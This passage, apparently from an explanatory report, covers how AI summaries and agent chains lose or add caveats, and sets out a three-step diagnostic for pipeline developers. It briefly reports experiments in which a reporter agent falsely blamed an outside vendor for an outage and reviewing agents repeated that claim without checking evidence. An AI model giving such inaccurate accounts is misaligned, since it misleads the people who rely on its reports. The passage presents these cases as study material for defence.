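Another of Ma and colleagues' scenarios shows that checking the original evidence can make a large difference. A reporter agent blames an outside vendor for a payments outage that the company caused itself, and a reviewing agent can look at the incident records before it publishes a conclusion. The reviewer blamed the vendor in 2 of the 438 runs in which it opened relevant evidence, and in 37 of the 42 runs in which it opened none. The agents chose whether to look, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

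The researchers then required a separate checker to approve the cause before it entered the official report. The checker worked from trusted records and did not see the reporter's claim to authority. In 20 new runs, all the reports were complete and none blamed the vendor.

A checker for summaries would likewise need the source sentence next to the summary sentence. Belem and colleagues suggest generating several candidates and rejecting any that change the source's level of certainty. If each candidate had an independent 40% chance of changing it, the chance that all four of four candidates did would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. But real candidates aren't independent, and if a model nearly always strengthens a particular sentence, all four may have the same fault. The checker can then only send the sentence back with an explanation or copy the source's wording.

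### What it costs to keep caveats

The most obvious drawback of copying caveats is longer messages, especially in long chains of agents. Copying only the caveats that limit a claim still in use would keep the text shorter, but someone has to decide which those are.

Needless hedging is harder to notice, because caveat survival doesn't measure it. If a model adds "may" to everything, a reader can't tell which claims were uncertain in the source. Asking recent models to be cautious can push them toward needless hedging, as in the peer-review experiment by Liao and colleagues.

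Summaries can also understate strong findings. If a large trial clearly shows that a drug prevents strokes, a summary saying it "may help some patients" could lead a doctor to withhold it. In one run of the office simulation, the approver had already approved the discount, but a later summary still reported that the committee had not been involved. The account owner held back the email and filed a second request for approval.

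Strict checks can also block good work. An earlier version of the incident-report check sometimes rejected causes that the evidence supported, which kept agents from finishing their reports. A developer should therefore measure added hedges, understated findings and unfinished tasks along with the caveats that remain.

### A three-step diagnosis

Someone running a pipeline can narrow down the cause without access to the model's training. The test needs a few hundred claims with caveats, taken from documents that the pipeline normally handles, and a similar number of plain claims to reveal needless hedging. It should count one-word hedges separately from long caveats. After a baseline run with the usual request, each step changes one thing:

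1. Raise the length limit, for example from 100 words to 300.
2. Ask for a paraphrase as long as the source.
3. Go back to the usual request and limit, and add an instruction to keep every claim as certain as it is in the source.

The patterns below are the most informative:

| Result | Most likely reading | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A higher limit restores long caveats | Lack of room | Whether the model needed the space or took the higher limit as a request for more detail |
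| Hedges are still missing from the equal-length paraphrase | Preference training, imitation or both | Which of them is responsible |
| The paraphrase keeps the hedges but the 300-word summary doesn't | The model treats summarizing as a reason to simplify | Whether it learned this from human summaries or from judges |
| The instruction restores hedges at the usual length | The model can keep them but gives them low priority | Where that priority came from |
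| No step helps | A format without a slot, a caveat that was lost earlier, or a strong habit | Which one, until someone inspects the agent's input and output format |

Real results will often be mixed. Suppose a pipeline produces these invented figures for caveat survival:

| Request | One-word hedges | Long caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Usual 100-word summary | 40% | 20% |
| 300-word summary | 45% | 65% |
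| Equal-length paraphrase | 50% | 90% |
| 100-word summary with the instruction | 75% | 25% |

The model dropped long caveats mainly for lack of room, which was not the main reason it dropped hedges. This developer should raise the length limit so that statements of scope fit, and keep the instruction so that the model retains words like "may". Either change alone would leave about half of the problem.

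With 200 claims behind each figure, differences of less than about 10 points may be due to chance, so the rise from 40% to 45% is no evidence that more room helped the model keep hedges. A longer summary also includes more claims, and the extra ones may have different kinds of caveat. The developer should compare only claims that appear in every version and check that the model wrote longer summaries when the limit rose.

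In a chain of agents, the test has to run separately at each handoff, using exactly what that agent received, because an agent whose input lacked the "may" will fail all three steps regardless of its training.
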